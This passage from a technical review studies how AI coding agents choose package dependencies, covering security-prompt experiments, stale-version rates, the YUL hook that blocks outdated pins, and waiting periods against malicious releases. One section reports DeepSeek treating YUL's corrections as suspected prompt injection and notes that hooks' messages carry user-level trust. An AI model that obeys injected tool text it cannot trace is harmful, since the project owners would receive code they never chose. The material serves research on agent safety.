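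These studies can't show how much each factor contributes. To find out, researchers would have to give the same model the same tasks with and without a repository and tools, then check the packages it chose for vulnerabilities known as of the same date. Until then, the 2.46% is weak evidence that agents choose better than models answering from memory, because the two chose from different sets of packages.

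### DepDec-Bench, a proposed benchmark

Giving every agent the same tasks would remove many of these differences. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* proposes to do this with DepDec-Bench, which would score an agent's choice of dependencies as well as whether its code passes the tests. It would check whether the agent reuses packages that the project already has, avoids adding ones it doesn't need, and picks versions that meet security and policy requirements.

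Existing benchmarks mostly ignore agents' choices of dependencies. For example, an agent might add a second package for making web requests to a project that already has one. The program would pass its tests, but the maintainers would have another package to keep up to date. Singla's master's thesis, *Rethinking Software Supply Chains in the Age of Generative Systems* (May 2026), lists unnecessary dependencies, poorly maintained packages and breaches of project policy as examples of problems a test suite can miss.

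DepDec-Bench does not seem to exist yet. The thesis includes the pull-request study but no finished benchmark, and its second half is about replacing dependencies with generated code. An agent writes only the functions a project uses from a package, so the project no longer needs it. In 180 trials, the replacements passed 99.8% of the checks that the original programs passed. Singla and Davis (2026) took up the same idea in July in *Software Supply Chains are Dead*. Such replacements would lower every rate discussed here, since generated code has no version to look up. They could still contain the same flaw as the original package, but no advisory would cover the generated code.

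Other groups are working on parts of what DepDec-Bench would measure. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) tests whether agents reuse functions already in a repository, but does not test reuse of packages. *Update from Hell* takes its tasks from real upgrades in which people had to repair the code. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) plans a policy experiment in which agents will receive a list of approved or prohibited packages. The lists will come from the five most downloaded packages for each registry, so the experiment will test whether agents follow the list more than whether they choose secure packages.

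## Four hundred web applications built with and without security instructions

Most pull requests change existing projects. An agent that builds an application from scratch has more to decide, including how users log in, where the server stores their sessions, and which packages to use for these tasks. Andročec tested how these decisions change when the prompt asks for security.

The experiment used 100 specifications for web applications, from single-purpose tools to platforms with several kinds of user. Forty-six call for server-side JavaScript on Node.js, 39 for Python and 15 for PHP. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and Codex CLI, running GPT-5.5, each built every application twice, using a different prompt each time. One prompt contained the specification and a request for a runnable program with a manifest. The other was the same but with an added paragraph of security requirements.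 This produced 400 applications, in 200 pairs.

The added paragraph was the same every time. It sets mandatory requirements, including hashed passwords, secure session cookies, protection against forged form submissions, and access control that keeps users out of each other's data. It also tells the agent to follow the OWASP Top 10, a list of common web security risks that includes "vulnerable and outdated components", but it doesn't otherwise mention dependencies.

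Nobody edited the generated code. Andročec ran npm audit on the Node.js applications and pip-audit on the Python ones to check their dependencies for known vulnerabilities, and used other scanners to read the source code and probe the running applications. After he set aside 832 likely false alarms, 6,721 findings remained. These findings are scanner alerts, and nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit them.

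### Fewer findings, but more high-severity ones

| | Without the paragraph | With the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per application, Claude Code | 20.15 | 13.18 |
| Findings per application, Codex | 20.04 | 13.84 |
| Direct dependencies per application, Claude Code | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Direct dependencies per application, Codex | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| High-severity findings in the applications' own code | 103 | 54 |
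| High-severity dependency advisories | 198 | 344 |
| All high-severity findings | 301 | 398 |

The paragraph of security instructions cut findings per application by 35% for Claude Code (95% confidence interval 29% to 40%) and by 31% for Codex. Most of the improvement was in problems that a scanner can detect from outside the application, such as missing security headers and cookies without protective settings. The effect seemed smaller for complex applications, at 26% to 30% compared with about 40% for simple ones, but the evidence for that difference is weak.

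Across the 200 pairs, high-severity findings in the applications' own code fell by nearly half, but high-severity dependency advisories rose by 74%, enough to raise the combined high-severity count. The total number of findings could still fall because dependency advisories of all severities make up only 22% of it.

The two agents look similar in total findings, but Codex accounts for most of the increase in high-severity ones. Codex's high-severity findings rose from 147 to 230, and Claude Code's rose from 154 to 168.

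Adding the paragraph of security instructions increased Claude Code's median build time from 180 to 350 seconds and Codex's from 129 to 168, although Andročec describes the extra words in the prompt as its only drawback.

A smaller pilot had more favourable results. In *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, Andročec (2026) had Claude Code build six applications twice, once with security requirements and once without. He reviewed the findings by hand and found nothing High or Critical in the six versions built with security requirements. The dependency scanners reported no vulnerable packages in any of the twelve programs.

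The larger experiment revises that conclusion. Its 156 Python applications had 676 advisories reported by pip-audit, an average of more than four each, while the pilot's eight Python programs had none. The pilot's small size may not fully explain this difference. Its programs may have used different packages, or the scans may have used advisory data from different dates.

### Advisories per application and per dependency

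An application with more dependencies usually has more advisories, even if the agent chooses each package just as carefully. To allow for this, Andročec compared the 86 pairs in which both Node.js applications had a manifest. These pairs contain 526 of the 542 high-severity dependency advisories.

| Average over the 86 pairs | Without | With | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct dependencies per application | 4.49 | 9.87 | 2.20 |
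| High-severity advisories per application | 2.19 | 3.93 | 1.79 |
| Advisories per direct dependency, all applications pooled | 0.487 | 0.398 | 0.82 |
| Advisories per direct dependency, averaged over applications | 0.366 | 0.371 | 1.01 |

Dependencies increased by more than advisories did, so the pooled rate per dependency fell by 18%:

$$\frac{1.79}{2.20} \approx 0.82$$

The pooled rate gives more weight to applications with many dependencies. The last row averages the applications' individual rates, so every application counts equally, and this average barely changed.

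Someone who runs the application needs the total number of advisories, because the team has to review or fix each one. A flaw in one package is just as dangerous even if nine others are sound.

The rate is more useful for judging the agent's choices. It didn't rise, so although the paragraph made agents pick more packages, the packages were no worse on average.

However, adding packages with no advisories lowers the rate without making the application safer. Suppose an application has four dependencies and two advisories, or 0.5 advisories per dependency. If the agent adds six such packages, the rate drops to 0.2, but the application still has two advisories.

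The 86 applications built with the paragraph of security instructions had roughly 460 more direct dependencies than their counterparts. Andročec traced all the advisories from newly added packages to three packages, which agents added about 100 times in total. The other roughly 360 additions brought no high-severity advisories and lowered the average.

This weakens his claim that the extra advisories follow automatically from a larger number of dependencies. That would be true if every package carried a similar risk, but here an agent could have added a dozen packages with no high-severity advisories, or one package with five.

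### Three packages and their build tools

Of the 344 high-severity advisories in the applications built with the paragraph, 124 also appear in the matching application built without it. The other 220 come from packages that the agent added only when it had the paragraph. Another 74 advisories appear only in applications built without it, so the net increase is 146.

| Package added | What it does | Pairs | Advisories | Advisories per pair |
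|---|---|---|---|---|
| connect-sqlite3 | Stores visitors' sessions in an SQLite database | 34 | 170 | 5 |
| bcrypt | Hashes passwords | 58 | 116 | 2 |
| sqlite3 | Connects a program to an SQLite database | 8 | 40 | 5 |

The advisories concern separate build-tool packages, not these three packages themselves. Both bcrypt and sqlite3 contain compiled code, so installing them means downloading a prebuilt copy or compiling one. Older versions rely on the build tools to do this.

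Snyk's *clean-node-api*, a scan of an unrelated project, shows the chain of dependencies. The project declares bcrypt 5.1.1, which depends on the download tool node-pre-gyp 1.0.11, which depends on tar 6.2.1, a package for unpacking archives. The scan lists six vulnerabilities in that copy of tar, three of them high-severity. In another project Snyk scanned, sqlite3 5.1.7 brings in the same version of tar. Snyk's *connect-sqlite3* lists no vulnerabilities in the session store itself, but that package depends on sqlite3.

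Looking up only the packages named in the manifest, as Singla and colleagues did for pull requests, would miss all 220 of these advisories.

The flaws in tar can be serious. NVD's *CVE-2026-23745 Detail* describes one that lets a malicious archive overwrite files outside the folder where it should unpack, and OSV's *CVE-2026-23745* (2026) rates it 8.2 (High). But these tools normally run during installation, so a visitor to the finished website would have no obvious way to reach them. An attacker would more likely need to tamper with an archive that the installer downloads.

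### Why the counts overlap

The three packages' counts add up to 326, although only 220 advisories are new. If an application uses both bcrypt and connect-sqlite3, both can depend on the same copy of tar. The scanner reports that copy once, but Andročec attributes the finding to both packages.

The published totals fit a simple pattern exactly. Suppose each application that added one or both SQLite packages gained five findings, and each that added only bcrypt gained two. Suppose also that bcrypt's two are among the five when an application has both. If 34 applications added an SQLite package and another 25 added only bcrypt, the total is

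$$34 \times 5 + 25 \times 2 = 220$$

On this reading, 33 of the 34 applications that added connect-sqlite3 also added bcrypt, and the eight that added sqlite3 are among the 34. This is a reconstruction from the totals, so individual applications may differ. If it's right, replacing bcrypt alone would remove 50 of the 220 findings, because the SQLite packages would still bring in the rest. A developer would have to replace both the password library and the session store to remove them all.

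The number of separate flaws is probably much smaller than 220. According to npm, its audit command also reports a package as vulnerable when that package can only be installed with a vulnerable version of another package. Among the build tools, node-gyp uses make-fetch-happen, which uses cacache, which uses tar. One flaw in tar can therefore produce findings for several packages, even if the other packages' own code is sound.

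Andročec calls all these findings advisories, but 344 is probably closer to a count of flagged packages, added up across applications. The figure is still useful for comparing the two prompts, because the same tool scanned both sets of applications, but it would be misleading to report that the paragraph introduced 146 new flaws.

Counting each affected application once shows more clearly how widespread the problem is. Of the 87 Node.js applications that had a manifest and were built with the paragraph of security instructions, at least 67 (77%) had a high-severity advisory among their dependencies. The agents could install packages and run the program, so unlike the PinTrace models, they weren't relying on memory alone.

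### A newer bcrypt doesn't have the flagged tools

Andročec attributes the extra exposure to the choice of library. For bcrypt, the choice of version could matter just as much. The manifest for version 6.0.0 (Campbell's *bcrypt*) lists only two dependencies, and neither is tar or node-pre-gyp. The maintainers dropped node-pre-gyp in 2025 and now ship precompiled files inside the package.

Any application that got a vulnerable tar through bcrypt must therefore have used bcrypt version 5 or earlier. Andročec doesn't report which versions the agents declared, but a range such as `^5.1.1` would produce this result because it excludes version 6. The agents may have written the version that appears most often in older code, as the PinTrace models did with requests 2.31.0. If so, changing the version number in the manifest would fix the problem without replacing bcrypt.

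The SQLite packages are harder to fix this way. Mapbox's *sqlite3* manifest for version 6.0.1 requires tar 7.5.10 or later, which removes the old copy. Pkg Stats' *sqlite3* page reproduces the maintainers' notice that the package is deprecated and its repository unmaintained. Upgrading would remove the current findings, but there may be nobody to fix future flaws.

The latest connect-sqlite3 release that Snyk lists dates from June 2025, before sqlite3 6.0.1 existed, and probably doesn't allow that version. A developer who needs a session store would do better to switch packages than to wait for an update.

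### Applications that used other libraries

Other packages do the same jobs without the flagged build tools. For example, bcryptjs hashes passwords with the same method as bcrypt, argon2 uses a different method that also satisfies the security paragraph, and better-sqlite3 connects to SQLite databases.

Of the Node.js applications built with the paragraph, 79 declared at least one package from either group. Twelve of these used only the alternatives and had no high-severity advisories. The other 67 used at least one of bcrypt, connect-sqlite3 and sqlite3, and averaged 5.1 high-severity advisories.

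The 12 applications averaged 9.1 direct dependencies, compared with 10.6 for the others, and five came from the most complex group of specifications, so they were not simply smaller programs. Claude Code built 11 of them. Among Claude Code's applications alone, the averages were 0 for those 11 and 5.17 for the rest, so the difference between the two agents doesn't explain the result. Claude Code's greater use of the alternatives may partly explain why its high-severity findings rose so much less than Codex's.

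This comparison is weaker evidence than the clean split suggests, because Andročec drew up the two lists after finding which packages brought in the advisories. The first list contains the packages responsible for nearly all the advisories, so applications that avoid those packages are almost bound to have few or none. The comparison does show that the alternatives brought in no high-severity advisories of their own, at least on the day of the scan.

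The agents also chose the libraries themselves, so the 12 applications may differ from the other 67 in ways the available figures don't show. Andročec presents the result as a hypothesis to test.

The prompt may have influenced the choice more than he allows. He writes that the paragraph names capabilities but no packages, yet it asks for passwords hashed with "bcrypt or Argon2", and both hashing methods share their names with npm packages. An agent that follows the wording literally might install the package for whichever method is named first. Mentioning only Argon2 could be enough to change the password library, though it would not change the session store.

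### Security features for applications without users

Some of the added packages did work that the application didn't need. Of the 46 Node.js specifications, 20 describe an application with no users, accounts, roles or sessions. Andročec could compare 38 pairs of applications built from these specifications. In these pairs, 17 of the applications built without the security paragraph (45%) declared a package for logins or sessions, compared with 36 of those built with it (95%).

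The wording of the prompts helps explain this. One of the simplest specifications is for a Python page that has a single text box, greets visitors by name and needs no database. The security version of that prompt still requires hashed passwords and access control for each user, although the page has no passwords or accounts. Many of the agents seem to have added features to make such requirements apply instead of ignoring them.

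Some of these packages may have been useful even in applications without accounts. A common protection against forged form submissions stores a secret token in the visitor's session, and the paragraph requires this protection on every request that changes data. Still, a developer who wanted a simple calculator would be maintaining a session store and its build tools for very little benefit. Andročec recommends matching the security requirements to what the application does, which would avoid some of these packages.

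This also complicates the main comparison, because the paragraph changed both how securely the agents built each application and how much they built. The experiment can't show how many of the extra advisories came from protecting the specified features and how many came from features nobody had asked for.

### What the scans could not cover

The increase from 198 to 344 comes entirely from Node.js. Andročec ran no dependency scanner on the 60 PHP applications, so their count of zero vulnerable packages doesn't mean that PHP packages are safer.

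Andročec did scan the Python applications, but pip-audit reports advisories without a severity. The high-severity counts therefore exclude all 676 Python advisories, some of which would probably be rated High or Critical. He doesn't break them down by prompt, so the published results don't show whether the security instructions made the Python figures better or worse. OSV has severity scores for many Python advisories, so some of the missing ratings could be looked up there.

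Each agent built each application only once per prompt, and a second run might have used different packages, such as bcryptjs instead of bcrypt. This variation is unlikely to explain the growth in dependencies, since all 86 Node.js pairs declared more of them with the paragraph. But in the comparison between libraries, one group has only 12 applications, so a few different choices could change its average.

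Andročec proposes three further versions of the prompt. One would add a paragraph of the same length with no security content, to test whether a longer prompt alone changes the results. Another would ask for the same protections but forbid new direct dependencies. The third would name libraries such as argon2, bcryptjs and better-sqlite3, and he predicts that it would remove essentially all the high-severity dependency advisories. A fourth version could keep bcrypt but require version 6 or later, which would help separate the effect of choosing another library from that of choosing a newer release.

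## Sixty tasks for agents that can look up the latest release

The agents in Andročec's experiment could install packages, but many of their applications still depended on old releases of bcrypt. His results don't show whether the agents looked up those versions or reproduced them from training data. For *YUL* (November 2026), Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm kept their agents' full transcripts, so they could see where the version numbers came from.

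The sixty tasks are based on the ten most-downloaded packages in each of six ecosystems: Maven, npm, PyPI, Go, Cargo (for Rust) and GitHub Actions. For each package, a coding agent wrote a one-line request for a feature, without mentioning any dependency. The NumPy task, for example, is to create a Python project that does heavy calculations with arrays and matrices.

Two agents did each task three times. Claude Code ran Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenCode, which works with other companies' models, ran DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Both agents could run commands and query the registries.

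### Stale versions and vulnerable versions

The study counts stale versions, which are declared versions or ranges that don't allow the package's latest stable release. When the latest release of requests is 2.34.2, `requests==2.31.0` is stale, but `requests>=2.31.0` is not, because it allows 2.34.2.

Many stale versions are also vulnerable, since maintainers usually fix flaws in new releases, but neither property implies the other. Flask 2.3.3 was out of date long before February 2026, when it seems to have had its first known vulnerability. The latest release can also be vulnerable until the maintainers release a fix.

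The researchers didn't look up advisories, so their rates aren't comparable with PinTrace's. To connect outdated dependencies with security, they cite a 2015 finding by Cox and colleagues that systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security issues. That figure compares whole systems and doesn't give the risk of any one outdated version.

Dependencies that people choose usually become stale later, as new releases come out. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (2025) allows for this by counting a pin as stale only if a newer version was already out when the developers released their own software. The versions in the KTH study were already out of date when the agent wrote them.

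### Where the version numbers came from

The researchers left out runs in which the agent never declared the package behind the task. The table shows how many of the remaining runs were stale.

| Ecosystem | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 (100%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| Maven | 6 of 30 (20%) | 19 of 30 (63%) |
| Go | 3 of 30 (10%) | 3 of 23 (13%) |
| Cargo | 3 of 26 (12%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
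| PyPI | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| npm | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

The overall rates depend heavily on GitHub Actions. Without it, they fall to 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. Maven accounts for the rest of the gap between the two agents. In the other four ecosystems combined, 7% of Opus's runs and 6% of DeepSeek's were stale.

The ecosystems with few stale runs have a command that finds the latest release and writes it into the manifest. For Go, both agents ran `go get` with `@latest`. They used `cargo add` for Rust, `npm install` for JavaScript and `uv add` for Python. An agent that uses one of these commands doesn't have to supply a version number. In the stale Cargo runs, the agents typed a version instead.

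GitHub Actions has no such command. The agent has to write a line such as `actions/checkout@v4` into a configuration file, and in every run both agents did so from memory. The latest release of that plugin was v7.0.1. The tag `v4` moves to each new release within version 4, so a stale tag can still bring in some fixes. These agents named real plugins at old versions, whereas the models that SSCGuard tested often invented plugins.

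On the Maven tasks, much depended on whether the agent was in the habit of looking up versions. Opus checked Maven Central, the Java registry, before writing the manifest in 24 of 30 runs. DeepSeek did so in 14, mostly to find the version of Spring Boot, a web framework. It wrote the versions of other libraries from memory. In all three runs of one task, it used version 5.11.4 of the testing package junit-jupiter, although 6.1.3 was out.

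Looking up a version didn't always help. DeepSeek twice used a Maven search service with an outdated index, which listed an old Spring Boot release as the newest. In another run it found that the latest MySQL connector was 26.7.0, the first release under a new numbering scheme, but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability".

The zeros for npm are weak evidence. Only three of the ten npm tasks produced usable runs for Opus, probably because the most-downloaded npm packages are small helpers that other packages install. Even if a quarter of its npm choices were stale, nine independent runs would all show no stale choices about 8% of the time. The old bcrypt releases in Andročec's applications also suggest that stale npm choices do occur. An agent building a whole application may write package.json by hand, where it can easily enter a version from memory.

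### Older versions chosen on purpose

Some stale versions were sensible choices. Both agents used version 0.24 of golang.org/x/tools, a set of Go packages, because later releases need a newer version of Go than the machine had. Another task required a Kotlin project to run on Java 7. In most runs the agents chose Kotlin 1.5.32 or 1.6.21 for compatibility, and DeepSeek found one that worked by trying to build the project with one older release after another.

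These choices could account for a large share of the stale runs outside GitHub Actions. Each agent had one stale Go run in each of the three rounds, and these may all come from the same task, presumably the one for golang.org/x/tools. If so, each agent had a reason for every old Go package it chose.

A fairer score would count a version as stale only if a newer one would have worked. That is harder to measure, because someone has to build the project with the newer release.

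### How YUL checks a manifest

The researchers also built a tool that stops agents from saving stale package versions. The tool, which shares the study's name, YUL, uses hooks, programs that a coding agent's software runs automatically at fixed points. YUL runs just before the agent writes a file or executes a command, so it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

Suppose the agent is about to save a requirements.txt file with three dependencies. YUL reads the new text before it reaches the disk, looks up each package on PyPI and finds a problem with every line:

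- `numpy==1.26.4` is a stale pin, because the latest release is 2.5.4. YUL suggests 2.5.4.
- `pandas<3` excludes the latest release, 3.0.6. YUL suggests the range `>=3.0.6,<4.0.0`.
- `numpyfast` doesn't exist on PyPI. YUL asks for a real package instead.

YUL then blocks the write and returns these corrections to the model, which edits the file and tries again. YUL checks the second attempt the same way and allows the write only when every dependency passes. It would have accepted `pandas>=2`, which allows 3.0.6.

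YUL applies the same check to install commands. It compares the version in `npm install react@19.3.1` with the latest release before the command runs, but lets `npm install react` through because that command installs the latest release.

PinTrace's version list also gave models current information, but the researchers had to compile it in advance and the models could ignore it. YUL looks up a package only when the agent chooses it, and rejects any answer that doesn't match the result.

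The check only ensures that a version is current on the day the agent writes it. The numpy 2.5.4 pin will go stale with the next release, and the suggested pandas range will go stale when version 4 comes out.

### Corrections that worked and corrections that failed

The researchers ran all 60 tasks three more times with YUL installed. Opus first tried to write a stale version in 42 runs, and 39 of those (93%) ended on the latest release. For DeepSeek, 52 of 54 such runs (96%) ended on the latest release. Stale versions remained in about 2% of Opus's valid runs and 1% of DeepSeek's.

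These figures cover only the package behind each task. In one DeepSeek run, YUL corrected four GitHub Actions plugins, but the run counts once.

In two of Opus's three failures, YUL didn't read a separate section of the Rust manifest for one type of Windows machine. In the third, Opus kept an older version for compatibility. YUL can also miss dependencies in a manifest written as a program, such as Python's older setup.py. One DeepSeek run built its list of packages with Python code, so YUL couldn't read the list without running the code.

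DeepSeek's two failures are stranger. YUL suggested releases newer than the model's training data, and DeepSeek sometimes concluded that the message was a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. It expressed this suspicion in nine GitHub Actions runs and two Maven runs. In one run, it reasoned that "v7 doesn't exist", although v7 was the current release.

Opus accepted the same suggestions without comment, but that may not reflect better judgement. Claude Code tells the model to treat messages from hooks as if they came from the user. OpenCode returned YUL's text as an error from the file-writing tool, so DeepSeek could not tell who had written it. An unexplained instruction to install unfamiliar code deserves some suspicion, and in one run DeepSeek sensibly checked the suggestions against the official tags on GitHub before accepting them.

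The success rates also include corrections that may have been harmful. All three stale Go runs with YUL installed ended on the latest release. If these runs were again for the golang.org/x/tools task, YUL overrode a reasonable decision and left the project needing a newer version of Go. The study reports no test of whether the finished programs worked, so these runs count as successes.

### Waiting before installing a new release

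The latest release can also be malicious. On 31 March 2026 an attacker used the account of axios's lead maintainer to publish two altered versions. The security company GitGuardian reports in *Supply chain attacks every other morning* that Dependabot moved a public project to one of them five minutes after its release. At least 895 public repositories upgraded to a malicious version. If an agent had tried to declare the previous, safe version during those hours, YUL would probably have blocked it and suggested the malicious one.

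For this reason, many projects wait a few days before they accept a new release. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, tested this delay on 12 attacks in which someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. The remaining release has no known removal time. Since none of the others stayed online for more than two and a half days, a three-day wait would also have kept out 40.

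William Woodruff, who made the case for waiting periods in November 2025, found a less favourable result. According to *package managers need to cool down* (2026), eight of the ten attacks he examined lasted less than a week, and a 14-day wait would have stopped nine. Both samples leave out any attacks that nobody has discovered.

*on dependency cooldowns* (2025) objects that nobody knows how long attacks would last if everyone waited. If victims are the ones who notice an attack, a universal delay would only postpone its discovery. The objection is weaker where security companies scan new releases without waiting for users to install them. These counts of how long attacks lasted don't show how each one was discovered, which would be helpful to know.

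Few projects set a waiting period while it was optional. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, found 135 adopters among 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot. Most chose seven days, which may partly reflect the settings of security checkers, whose warnings prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions made purely for security.

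Defaults have since made the practice much more common. Since July, Dependabot has waited three days before proposing a routine update, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). The package manager pnpm waits one day by default, but it still accepts a newer release when no older one fits the request. Several other installers, including npm, pip and uv, have an optional setting for a wait. *package managers need to cool down* found no plans for such a setting in Maven.

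Waiting to install new releases can delay security fixes as well as keep out attacks. An installer with a seven-day wait and no exceptions would have kept choosing Django 6.0.1 for a week after 6.0.2 came out with six security fixes. Dependabot avoids this by proposing security updates immediately. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the wait when the installed version has an advisory.

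A better target for agents is therefore the newest release that has no known vulnerability and has been out for a few days, with fixes exempt from the wait. YUL would sometimes reject that version as stale. A waiting period doesn't screen out versions that models reproduce from training data, because those are usually months or years old.

GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* acknowledges that waiting does little against a dormant backdoor, a compromised build system or sabotage by a maintainer. pnpm has another optional check, which refuses a release if the evidence of its origin is weaker than it was for an earlier release. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, this check flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, while a one-day wait kept out more than twice as many. The check also blocked the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages, 14 of them because of one release of semver that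 a maintainer had published by hand to fix a vulnerability.

### Pins, ranges and lockfiles

YUL accepts both an exact pin on the latest release and a range that includes it, but the two behave differently over time. Rahman, Marley and colleagues (2025), in *Which Is Better For Reducing Outdated and Vulnerable Dependencies*, followed about 16,000 dependencies of leading npm, PyPI and Cargo packages. They estimated how quickly other kinds of declaration led to an outdated or vulnerable version, compared with a pin. They counted a version as vulnerable only if a fix was available.

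| What the declaration allows | Example | Rate of becoming outdated | Rate of becoming vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exact version | `5.0.1` | 1 | 1 |
| Small fixes only | `~3.1.1` | 0.75 | 1.48 |
| Anything within the major version | `^1.2.0` | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| A range with fixed limits | `>1.2.3 <4.0.0` | 0.62 | 2.69 |
| Any later version | `>=1.0.0` | 0.01 | No cases |

Dependencies that could update freely within a major version became vulnerable at 57% of the rate for pinned ones. But dependencies that allowed only small fixes became vulnerable at a higher rate than pinned ones, which is odd because such a range accepts the pinned version and later fixes. Rahman and colleagues point to 1,553 packages whose maintainers fixed a flaw in only one major version, so projects on older major versions never got the fix. That could explain why a narrow range would be no better than a pin,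 but not why it would be worse.

More likely, developers who choose different kinds of declaration behave differently. In the same data, 98% of the changes between outdated and current, or vulnerable and fixed, happened when developers edited the version without changing the kind of declaration. The table may therefore reflect how carefully each group maintains its projects as much as the effect of the declaration itself.

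He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025), in *Pinning Is Futile*, avoided this problem by simulating both choices for the same projects. They took 20,000 npm projects, pinned every direct dependency to the lowest version its range allowed, and compared the results with the original manifests over a year. Pinning raised the average number of vulnerable dependencies from 2.13 to 2.70. The simulation puts pinning at a disadvantage because the pins are never updated during the year.

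Pinning versions also did little to keep out malicious updates, which is often why developers do it. The average number of dependency links that could still update automatically fell only from 432 to 428, because most of them belong to transitive packages. In projects with more than 498 dependencies, pinning was likely to increase the number, because conflicting pins cause npm to install extra copies of a package, and each copy can bring in more packages that update automatically.

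Both groups recommend version ranges with a lockfile, which fixes the versions of both direct and transitive packages. An agent that writes a manifest for an application should therefore save the lockfile too. In the npm study, 44% of the GitHub repositories had saved one. Someone still has to update the lockfile, because it also keeps vulnerable versions in place.

GitHub Actions needs different treatment, so YUL replaced tags such as `v4` with exact commit identifiers. Neither malicious changes nor fixes then reach the project until somebody edits the file. Help Net Security's *Your dependencies are 278 days out of date* reports the monitoring company Datadog's finding that 71% of organisations never use commit identifiers for any plugin.

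### Agents that check for advisories by default

YUL tests whether a version is the latest, but an agent's software could check for known vulnerabilities instead. GitHub documents a default check of this kind for three agents, the first of which was its own Copilot coding agent, now called Copilot cloud agent. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025) announced in October that the agent would look up newly added dependencies in GitHub's advisory database.

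In June, GitHub extended the check to other agents that work directly in GitHub repositories, including Claude and OpenAI Codex (GitHub, *Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026). If the lookup finds a problem, the agent tries to fix it before finalising the pull request. The check is free and on by default, although repository administrators can turn it off (GitHub, *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools*, 2026).

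Whether GitHub checks dependencies by default depends on where the agent runs. GitHub's *Application card* describes automatic dependency analysis for the cloud agent but not for Copilot CLI, which runs on a developer's own computer. For agents outside its own service, GitHub (2026) offers a preview of a lookup tool that the developer must enable and then ask the agent to use. GitHub's default check therefore may not cover work done with Claude Code or Codex running locally.

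An advisory check would allow most older versions that were chosen deliberately, because it flags only versions with known flaws. It would also allow many stale versions, some of which will have advisories later. GitHub announced that its checks had prevented "hundreds" of potential leaks and vulnerabilities by June 2026, but that total also includes flaws in the code and exposed passwords. Singla and colleagues studied agents' pull requests from July 2025 or earlier, so the 2.46% rate they found describes agents without this check.
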